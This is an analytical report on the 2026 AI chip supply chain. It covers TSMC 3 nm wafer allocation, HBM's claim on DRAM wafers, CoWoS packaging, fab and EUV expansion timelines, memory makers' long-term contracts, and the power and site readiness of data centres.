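AI designers could easily afford to pay more for wafers. Logic wafers made up only 13 percent of component spending in 2025, so doubling the price of every wafer would have raised component costs by about 13 percent. Components are also a small part of a chip's selling price. In Epoch's model, the parts of an H200 cost about $3,480, while even the older H100 sold for around $25,000. AI designers had only a tenth of the wafer supply, so they could have doubled their share by taking one in nine of the wafers that went to other buyers.

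That changed in 2026, when the main AI chips moved to 3 nm together. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang, lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3, along with AMD's MI350, which already used 3 nm. Nvidia's new Vera CPU and several networking chips use it as well. The report estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

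At those shares, outbidding others brings much less. If AI designers took every remaining 3 nm wafer, their supply would rise by about two-thirds in 2026 but by only 16 percent in 2027. (Some of the phone chips would have left 3 nm anyway, because their designers planned to move to 2 nm.)

TSMC can't quickly add more 3 nm capacity because it must build cleanroom space before it can install machines. It is moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs to free 3 nm lines. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put 3 nm capacity in the second quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. That is a fifth to a third more than Epoch's estimate of TSMC's monthly shipments in late 2025, but was still too little to meet demand.

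### What HBM takes from other memory buyers

Memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, so HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that began to replace HBM3E in 2026.

The extra area has several causes. Thousands of vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, connect the dies in a stack and take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. HBM also moves far more data at once, so each die needs more circuitry to send and receive it. Stacking then adds losses, because one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, 11 percent of stacks would fail.

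Their figures imply that HBM made up roughly 9 percent of all DRAM bits demanded in 2026. At three times the area per bit, it would need a little over a fifth of the wafers. Each extra bit of HBM displaces about three bits of other DRAM, and HBM was absorbing most of the industry's new capacity, which left phone and PC makers short of memory. The shortage also affects AI companies, because their servers need ordinary DRAM too. Nvidia's Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as the earlier Grace.

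Weaker sales of phones and PCs could free some manufacturing capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would release 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. That equals nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, or about 27 percent of demand. They thought a fall of 10 to 15 percent more likely and believed that memory makers had already allowed for it.

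Memory makers also had a reason not to switch more wafers to HBM because, by March 2026, the price of ordinary DRAM had risen so far that its profit margins were close to or higher than those on HBM under existing contracts. To get more HBM, chip designers would probably have to pay more than those contracts specified. Some big customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

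### Moving phone wafers to AI chips

Higher memory prices also affect the supply of logic wafers. They make phones more expensive, which may reduce phone sales and make some of the 3 nm wafers that would have gone to phones available for AI chips.

Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. If TSMC used 5 percent of them for AI chips instead, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7 chips. With 25 percent, or 109,000 wafers, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

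The Rubin figure looks low because it works out to only about six GPUs per wafer. A Rubin uses two compute dies of roughly the H100's size, so even if half of the 60 or so dies on a wafer failed, the wafer would still yield 15 GPUs. The estimate may include wafers for the CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU, or count only chips that TSMC could finish within the year. SemiAnalysis sells its model and publishes only part of the workings, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right. The 0.7 million figure is best taken as a rough guide to scale.

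However many extra GPUs the wafers could yield, each one needs memory. At 288 gigabytes each, 0.7 million Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly 5 percent of the year's demand on SemiAnalysis's figures. If customers have already claimed all the HBM, memory still limits output, and the extra wafers would add dies but no finished chips.

In principle, the memory could also come from phones. A 10 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 11 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. The same wafer area could produce some 3.7 billion gigabits of HBM, more than the 1.6 billion that the 0.7 million Rubins need. But TSMC can't bring this about by reallocating its own wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would have to decide to convert theirs and have enough equipment to stack the dies. The stacks would also have to run at the speed Nvidia wants, which suppliers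 were finding difficult with HBM4.

### The position in late 2026

In January 2026, TSMC's managers said the main bottleneck for AI was the company's own wafer supply rather than electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the earnings call. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, later joked at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share with customers, and that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, then asked him for more on the same stage.

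Reports disagree on how scarce packaging capacity is. In March, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. In July, Wei called it "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (2026) reported shortages of 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity. By October, Huang was promising enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

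TSMC's planning may explain much of this. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers can fill. If it matches packaging capacity to wafer output, both will run near their limits, and either can look like the bottleneck. Packaging is still easier than wafers to find elsewhere. Firms such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Intel offers a rival method called EMIB. Wei said in July that rival packagers would help TSMC sell wafers because packaging was still in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC also competes with Intel for this business, so its promise of ample capacity is partly meant to win customers.

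Packages are also getting bigger. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers If Intel’s Advanced Packaging* reports that TSMC now makes them at five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and plans to reach nine and then fourteen times. Fewer of these bigger packages fit on each CoWoS wafer. Epoch's sources expect capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40 percent more than a year earlier. If the average package also grew by 40 percent in area, TSMC would package no more chips than before.

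There are fewer ways to relieve a memory shortage. Epoch expected the HBM shortage to continue through 2027. Micron expects memory in general to stay short until at least 2028, according to *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The article also describes TSMC beginning work on its own DRAM at Nvidia's request, though neither company has commented on the plan. TSMC would have to build or convert factories before it could supply any memory.

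Shortages of smaller parts can also delay chips. On TSMC's October call, an analyst asked about HBM, packaging, the lasers in network equipment and ABF, an insulating film used in substrates (transcript in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Substrates are the small circuit boards beneath the packaged dies. Advanced ones also need a special glass cloth that few companies make, so a shortage of the cloth could delay chips whose expensive parts are ready.

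Even the supply of blank silicon wafers has tightened. Formosa Sumco, a Taiwanese supplier, said in November that its lines were full and that it was rationing 8-inch wafers, which go into power-management chips for AI servers, among other products. It also said that earlier capacity plans had often not allowed for logic, HBM and CoWoS growing at once, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026). The company was negotiating higher prices at the time, so it had a reason to stress scarcity. None of this shows that the supply of substrates, glass cloth or blank wafers limits total AI chip output in 2026, but a forecaster who tracks only the three main inputs could miss such a limit.

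### Why one bottleneck doesn't fit every buyer

Analysts often name a single bottleneck for the whole industry. The calculation should be done for each designer separately, because one company's spare parts don't automatically go to another. Take two invented designers:

| Designer | Chips its wafers could support | Chips its HBM could support | Chips it can make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
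| B | 50,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 150,000 | 130,000 |

The market makes only 130,000 chips, although it has enough memory and enough wafers in total for 150,000, because A is short of memory and B is short of wafers. Calculations from market totals can therefore overestimate output, even when every total is correct. A and B could trade, but HBM made for one chip may not suit another, and rivals have little reason to help each other.

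Real chip designers differ in the same way. Nvidia took 69 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 and stocked up on parts with long lead times, so a memory shortage may hurt smaller rivals more than Nvidia. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still got most of TSMC's advanced capacity in September 2026, while Amazon had recently gained more 3 nm wafers. Google and Amazon were adopting Intel's packaging to different degrees, which made them less dependent on CoWoS.

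In mid-2025, whether CoWoS packaging limited chip output depended on the version. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need the newer CoWoS-L, which remained scarce. Industry reports described unsold stock building up in the older CoWoS-S, which Google, Amazon and AMD used. More CoWoS-L capacity would have helped Nvidia build Blackwells but would not have increased Google's TPU output.

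## Estimating how fast chip factories can expand

A logic factory approved today will not add to the supply of AI chips for more than two years. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 therefore depend mostly on the factories already under construction and how quickly their output rises after they open.

### From approval to the first extra chips

The company first needs a site with permits, water and power. It then puts up the building and fits out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. It has to order production equipment well before the cleanroom is ready, because ASML's advanced machines take more than a year to arrive, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). Once the machines arrive, engineers install and tune them. They then run test wafers until customers accept the results, a step called qualification.

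TSMC's second Arizona factory gives a date for the later steps. By mid-October 2026 the building was complete and machines were going in, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reports. That is roughly nine months to a year. Combined with TSMC's rule of two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to reach full output, it gives a calendar for a factory approved in December 2026:

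| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company approves the factory and orders machines | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Cleanroom ready for machines | around the start of 2028 | around the start of 2029 |
| Volume production starts | end of 2028 | end of 2029 |
| First extra chips on sale | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| Full wafer output | end of 2029 | end of 2031 |

The six months between starting production and selling chips consist of the three to four months a wafer spends in the fab and the ten weeks Epoch AI allows between a finished wafer and a sale.

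Some announced schedules look much faster than this. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC probably already had the site and may have done some of the groundwork. Forecasters who count from the announcement will underestimate how long factories take.

Output also starts low. Suppose a factory's output rises steadily from zero to 30,000 wafers a month over 18 months. In its first year it makes 120,000 wafers, a third of the 360,000 it will make each year at full output.

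Early wafers also carry fewer good dies. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

A die the size of the H100's (8.14 square centimetres) has a yield of 44 percent at 0.10 defects per square centimetre. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67 percent, so the same wafers produce about 50 percent more good dies. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same change raises the yield only from 90 to 95 percent. Real yields on large dies are higher than the model's because designers can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. A new factory that copies an established process, as TSMC's new 3 nm factories will, should also start with fewer defects than the first factory on a new node.

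Packaging lines take much less time to add. In July 2026, equipment lead times were at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A company with floor space ready that ordered in December 2026 would get its machines between July and September 2027. With three months for installation and qualification and eight weeks from packaging to sale, the first extra chips would appear around the start of 2028, almost a year and a half before the fast case for logic. Companies can still change packaging output in 2028 by ordering equipment in 2027, but it is already too late to approve a new logic factory for that year.

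### What TSMC has under way

TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with the four or five it used to have under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Thirteen are in Taiwan, including packaging plants. The company normally stops adding much capacity to a process node once it reaches its target, but it has gone back to expand 3 nm. These are the next openings:

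| Factory | Process | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tainan, first new fab | 3 nm | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further new fab | 3 nm | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | more advanced than 3 nm | 2028 at the earliest |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) lists the second Arizona factory as 2 nm, which appears to be an error, since other accounts of TSMC's plans list it as 3 nm. The 2 nm expansion is in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

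In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capex plan at $60–64 billion and said it was too early to give a figure for later years. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, compared with an average forecast of about $75 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電明年資本支出上看900億美元！估3奈米產能利用率衝破120%* (2026). The two banks raised their estimates partly because equipment had become more expensive, so capacity will grow less than spending. On 10 November, TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion, according to 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*. This approval lets TSMC commit money to long-term projects and should not be added to a year's capex.

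JPMorgan's analysts expect TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly addition, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. They expect capex of $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028.

If all of JPMorgan's additions are for 3 nm, 2 nm and their successor, TSMC's capacity at these nodes would grow by about 55 percent in each of the two years, from a base of about 210,000 wafers a month. For 3 nm, the base uses the midpoint of TechNode's range for mid-2026, about 168,000 wafers a month. For 2 nm, it uses third-quarter revenue, which was 8 percent of TSMC's $46.7 billion total, or about 40,000 wafers a month at $30,000 a wafer, a price often quoted in the press. The true growth rate is probably closer to 50 percent or below, because TSMC was still adding capacity in late 2026, which makes the starting base larger.

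The supply of AI chips has been growing faster than that, partly because AI chip designers have taken wafers from phones and PCs. If AI's share of 3 nm output rises in 2027 as Chiam and colleagues expect, that shift would give AI chip designers over 40 percent more 3 nm wafers without any new capacity. It would also leave almost no 3 nm wafers to shift in 2028. AI chip designers could then take 2 nm wafers from phones, but otherwise their supply can grow only as TSMC adds wafers and better designs get more out of each one.

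CoWoS capacity can rise faster. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that the research firm TrendForce projected 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, somewhat more than Epoch AI's sources expected. For 2027, Chen cites market rumors of at least 200,000 wafers a month.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, estimates that TSMC's customers will need 2.17 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month (聯合新聞網, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). If capacity rose evenly from 125,000 to 200,000 wafers a month over the year, TSMC could package only about 1.95 million, roughly 10% less than demand. If capacity reached 200,000 by the summer, the gap would nearly close. The rumoured expansion would therefore roughly meet demand, but only if it came early in the year.

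### Memory makers' plans

SK hynix planned to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). Its next large addition, the first factory at a new site in Yongin, starts to ramp up in 2027. The company said its capex would rise significantly that year but gave no figure (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

Samsung planned to spend 76.8 trillion won (about $57.5 billion) on its chip division in 2026, 62 percent more than in 2025. Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that it planned another sharp increase for 2027. Micron was also raising its capital spending around the start of 2026, but said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what some key customers wanted.

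SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and attributes it to difficult manufacturing processes and the time needed to build factories (SK hynix, 2026). Samsung expects a tight market through 2028, and Micron expects one until at least 2028. All three have an incentive to predict a long shortage, because doing so encourages customers to sign contracts at high prices and investors reward it. Samsung's shares fell on the day it gave the shorter forecast, and a Morningstar analyst thought the forecast was the likely reason.

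New memory factories will also add less supply than their floor space suggests. The dies for the next two generations of HBM are larger and need more wiring steps, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK hynix told analysts that supply does not rise in proportion to investment and the number of fabs, and expected the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by only about 25 percent in 2027. HBM output can grow faster than this only by taking even more wafers from other memory. SK hynix also said that some chip designers are considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12, which would spread the same memory over more stacks and let them build more AI chips.

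### Machines or cleanrooms?

ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to raise capacity for the standard type by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, which implies a capacity of around 65 in 2026. Another 30 percent in 2028 would bring it to about 110. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the company was looking for ways to do more, but ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Its new Dutch campus won't add capacity in either year because the first phase will not be complete until 2029.

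How many wafers does one machine add? A wafer has to go through an EUV machine once for each layer that needs it. ASML rates its recent standard model at around 220 wafers an hour. Assume that it manages 60 percent of that in practice, and that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 passes. One machine then supports

220 × 24 × 30 × 0.6 ÷ 20 ≈ 4,750 wafers a month

With 42 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, roughly 4,800 wafers a month are enough for about 100,000 AI chips. This estimate is rough, because at 50 percent of the rated speed and 25 passes, output would be only about 3,200 wafers a month.

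Based on the first figure, TSMC would need 37 machines to add the 175,000 wafers a month that JPMorgan expects in 2028. Most of them would have to ship in 2027, when ASML plans to make about 85. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If they take the same share of EUV machines, about 46 would be left for logic, and TSMC would need most of those. TSMC can reduce the number it needs by converting 5 nm lines and upgrading machines it already has. Its plans look feasible, but they leave few machines for Samsung, Intel or new chipmakers.

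Cleanrooms are the tightest limit for now, as they were for TSMC's 3 nm lines in 2026, but that should change as new buildings open. The industry association SEMI expects 13 new 300 mm wafer factories or lines to begin operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to SMM's *SEMI*. Construction spending is set to rise by 33 percent in 2027 and 8 percent in 2028. Factories differ greatly in size, but a three-quarters increase in openings in one year will need more machines than ASML can supply with a 30 percent increase. EUV machines will probably become the tighter limit in late 2027 or 2028.

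Sales of other equipment are growing at a similar pace. SEMI (2026) published these forecasts in July:

| Equipment for | 2026 | 2028 | Growth over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafers | $78.0 billion | $104.7 billion | 34% |
| DRAM, including HBM | $38.8 billion | $56.9 billion | 47% |
| Flash storage (NAND) | $13.9 billion | $20.8 billion | 50% |
| Testing | $15.3 billion | $20.8 billion | 36% |
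| Assembly and packaging | $6.7 billion | $8.6 billion | 28% |
| All chip equipment | $165.9 billion | $229.5 billion | 38% |

Assembly and packaging equipment makes up only 4 percent of the 2026 total, which helps explain why TSMC can expand CoWoS much faster than wafer output. These are yearly purchases, so even flat sales would keep adding capacity. The rows for logic and DRAM also include machines that make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

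### Why suppliers invested late

TSMC spent about $36 billion on capex in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, but TSMC cut capex to around $30 billion in each of the next two years and didn't pass the 2022 level until 2025, when it spent about $41 billion. Capex takes two to three years to increase output, so the low budgets of 2023 and 2024 explain much of the shortage of advanced wafers in 2026.

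The caution made sense because a half-empty fab costs almost as much as a full one. A hypothetical fab that costs $20 billion, spread over five years, and can make 360,000 wafers a year would have to recover about $11,000 per wafer at full capacity. At half capacity, it would have to recover about $22,000 per wafer, before staff, materials and electricity. That is more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer.

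Memory makers had a more recent reason. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so when the industry builds too much, prices collapse for everyone. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and a profit of 83 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

Orders are also a poor guide to demand. When chips are scarce, customers order the same part from several suppliers and cancel once one of them delivers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that chip managers' real visibility of demand is "precisely zero". In the same article, Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies said that "nobody's scaling up" capacity for wafers or substrates. TSMC's 20 factories have since made that remark out of date. But Bajarin also described a fear of being stuck with idle capacity in seven or eight years, and that fear applies more strongly to factories that will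 open in 2029.

TSMC now sends its own teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and whether they have power, and Wei called the findings positive. Even if demand holds up, overseas factories will cut TSMC's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and perhaps 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026).

A capacity shortage costs chip designers much more than it costs TSMC. A wafer that TSMC sells for $20,000 can yield about 20 AI chips worth roughly $40,000 each, or $800,000 in all. After paying for other parts and its own costs, the designer still keeps far more than TSMC earns from the wafer. Designers therefore have good reason to pay for some of the risk of adding capacity.

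### Contracts that share the risk

Memory buyers have started to do so. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and these cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually run for five years. They keep the price within an agreed range and include deposits, which make it costly for a customer to order more than it wants or to back out of the contract. Samsung has contracts with 10 large customers and is negotiating with 10 more. It wants such agreements to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity by 2030.

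A deposit is better evidence of demand than an order without one, and it lets a memory maker approve a factory with less fear of the next glut. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes demand still under discussion as well as signed volumes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Small deposits would give a memory maker little protection if several big customers, all exposed to the same market, cut their AI spending together.

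### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Chip designers who can't get enough from TSMC have alternatives, mostly in packaging. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a whole interposer under the chips. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. It also expects ASE to reach 45,000 CoWoS-like wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. Their combined output would be about a third of TSMC's rumoured capacity, though much of that output will go to server CPUs. None of these options provides extra logic wafers.

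Samsung could add capacity at its first factory in Taylor, Texas, which had a working cleanroom by October 2026 and was starting to take in machines. The company plans volume production there in 2027, with chips for Tesla, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). If installation takes as long as in Arizona, volume production would start in the second half of 2027 and reach full output in 2028 or 2029. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2 nm orders in 2026 as in 2025, but its existing lines for 8 nm and below are already heading for full use, so it has little spare capacity before Taylor opens. JPMorgan still expects TSMC to stay about one process generation ahead of both Samsung and Intel.

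Terafab is much less certain. *台積電法說四大焦點* (周, 2026) describes it as a chip factory that Elon Musk plans in Texas as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, provided that TSMC runs any fab involved. Musk had said that TSMC might sublease part of the site "but nothing more than that". Even on the fast calendar for a factory approved in December 2026, Terafab would sell no chips before mid-2029. A new company without a proven manufacturing process would probably need longer, so a forecast to 2028 can leave Terafab out.

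## Checking whether data centres and power can keep up

A finished AI chip adds no compute until a data centre can power and cool it. Forecasters therefore estimate how much electricity the expected chips will need and check whether enough data centres will be ready to supply it.

### From chips to gigawatts

Epoch AI makes the conversion in two steps:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
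- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the power for the CPUs, memory and networking in its server, and the factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for sites owned by hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

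For example, 100,000 B200-class chips, at 2,100 watts each after the first step, need 210 MW of IT power, or 250 to 295 MW for the whole facility. They supply 253,000 H100e, so each H100e needs 0.83 kilowatts (kW) of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.2 kW with cooling.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief disclosed the 1.9 GW figure. That is about 1.1 kW for each of the lab's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, down from 1.6 kW a year earlier. This ratio can't confirm the chip estimate, because Epoch derived that estimate from the gigawatts. The chip estimate based on cloud spending gives almost 1.2 kW per H100 equivalent.

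The estimate of OpenAI's compute also depends on whether its 1.9 GW figure includes cooling. Epoch's conversion allows 1,450 watts per H100, close to the IT power per chip at xAI's Colossus 1 in 2024, so the conversion seems to leave cooling out. If the 1.9 GW includes cooling and the PUE is 1.3, OpenAI had only about 1.3 million H100e.

Single sites show the effect of newer chips more directly. The table combines Epoch AI's lists of the largest sites by power and by compute with its November 2026 figures:

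| Site | Date | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | September 2024 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 1.39 kW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
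| Hyperion (Meta) | planned for 2028 | 1,676 MW | 3,700,000 | 0.45 kW |

New Carlisle needs more power per H100e because it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. The Hyperion figure depends on a guess about which chips Meta will install.

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the compute sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8 times a year.

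Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full load together. At the same growth rate, 2026 sales would come to about 30 million H100e, which would need another 30 to 35 GW at 1.0 to 1.2 kW each. Epoch puts the cost of a typical AI data centre, including its chips, at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so capex of $1 trillion a year would pay for a similar amount, about 33 GW.

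### What has to be ready at the site

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the developer may have to wait up to a decade for new infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need Massive Energy Build-Out to Power AI Revolution*.

The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level its equipment can use. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, puts transformer lead times at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom.

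Whole data centres often go up faster than that. The sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Developers can build this fast only if they ordered the parts with long lead times before breaking ground, or found a site that already had them. Bajarin (2026), in *Counting Real AI Capacity*, argues that orders placed in 2024 and 2025 largely decided who would have usable capacity in 2027 and 2028.

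Gas turbines on the site let a data centre start before the grid connection is ready. The largest campuses proposed in 2025 would run entirely on their own off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Developers who generate power on site wait for a turbine maker instead of the utility, and in the United States they also need an air-quality permit. A campus that has announced its own power plant but has no delivery date for the turbines should count as late.

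The cooling system, the network and the availability of people to test them can each delay a data centre's opening. Bajarin writes that a campus can have its chips, racks and substation in place and still earn nothing because nobody has finished filling and testing the cooling loop, or because the only crew that can certify the racks is on another job.

The opening date is therefore

latest date among building, power, cooling, network and chips + time for testing

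Suppose a data centre's building is ready in March, the chips in April, the cooling in May, the network in June and the substation in December. The site opens early the next year because it has to wait for the substation, so faster chip deliveries would not help. The owner could send the chips to another site with spare power.

Small risks of delay add up quickly when every part has to be on time. Bajarin counts fourteen gates between a chip order and compute that a company can bill for. If each gate had an independent 95 percent chance of being on time, only 49 percent of sites would open on schedule. Real delays are correlated, because one shortage of electrical transformers affects many sites at once.

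Data centres are often late. NYU DRI reports that in 2026, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. It also reports that AEP Ohio, a utility, paused all new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't take the load. Such a pause mostly affects sites that would open years later, since projects with existing connection agreements can usually continue.

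### The largest single sites

The largest site matters because a lab can train a bigger model when more chips are close together. Epoch AI finds that since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which matches the yearly gain in energy efficiency.

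Both trends are based on very few data points. The power trend uses six records, two of which New Carlisle set by beating its own previous record. When Epoch varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the estimated growth in power ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

In November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana was the largest AI data centre by power, and Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest by compute. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in 2027. With its present mix of chips, that would be about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW in 2028 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW the same year.

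The sites due in 2028 have only about half the power expected from the ten-month trend. Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction plans change and the sample is small. Compute could still stay on trend. In June, Epoch expected two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, to pass 3.5 million H100e around the end of 2027. That forecast assumes chips that need about half as much power per H100e as those at Colossus 2.

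Epoch's projections have a mixed record even a few months ahead. In June 2026 it expected five sites to pass 800,000 H100e by the end of November:

| Site | June projection | Late November estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.82 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | below 0.64 million |
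| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | below 0.64 million |

The last two must be below 640,000 H100e because they aren't in the November top five. New Carlisle reached its projected capacity about four months late, based on the October date in Epoch's September list. Together, the five sites fell at least 14 percent short of their projections. Part of the gap comes from revised estimates rather than slow building, because the June list already put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in May. Colossus 2 met the June projection but had missed an older one. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) had forecast that it would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026.

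### Checking company claims from above

Companies announce the final size of a campus years before they finish it, so Epoch looks at what they have built. Modern AI data centres give off so much heat that most have large cooling units outdoors, visible in satellite images. Epoch identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat the cooling system can remove, which gives an upper limit on the power the computers inside can draw.

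At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Backup diesel generators need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and size, which gives a rough idea of the whole site's planned power.

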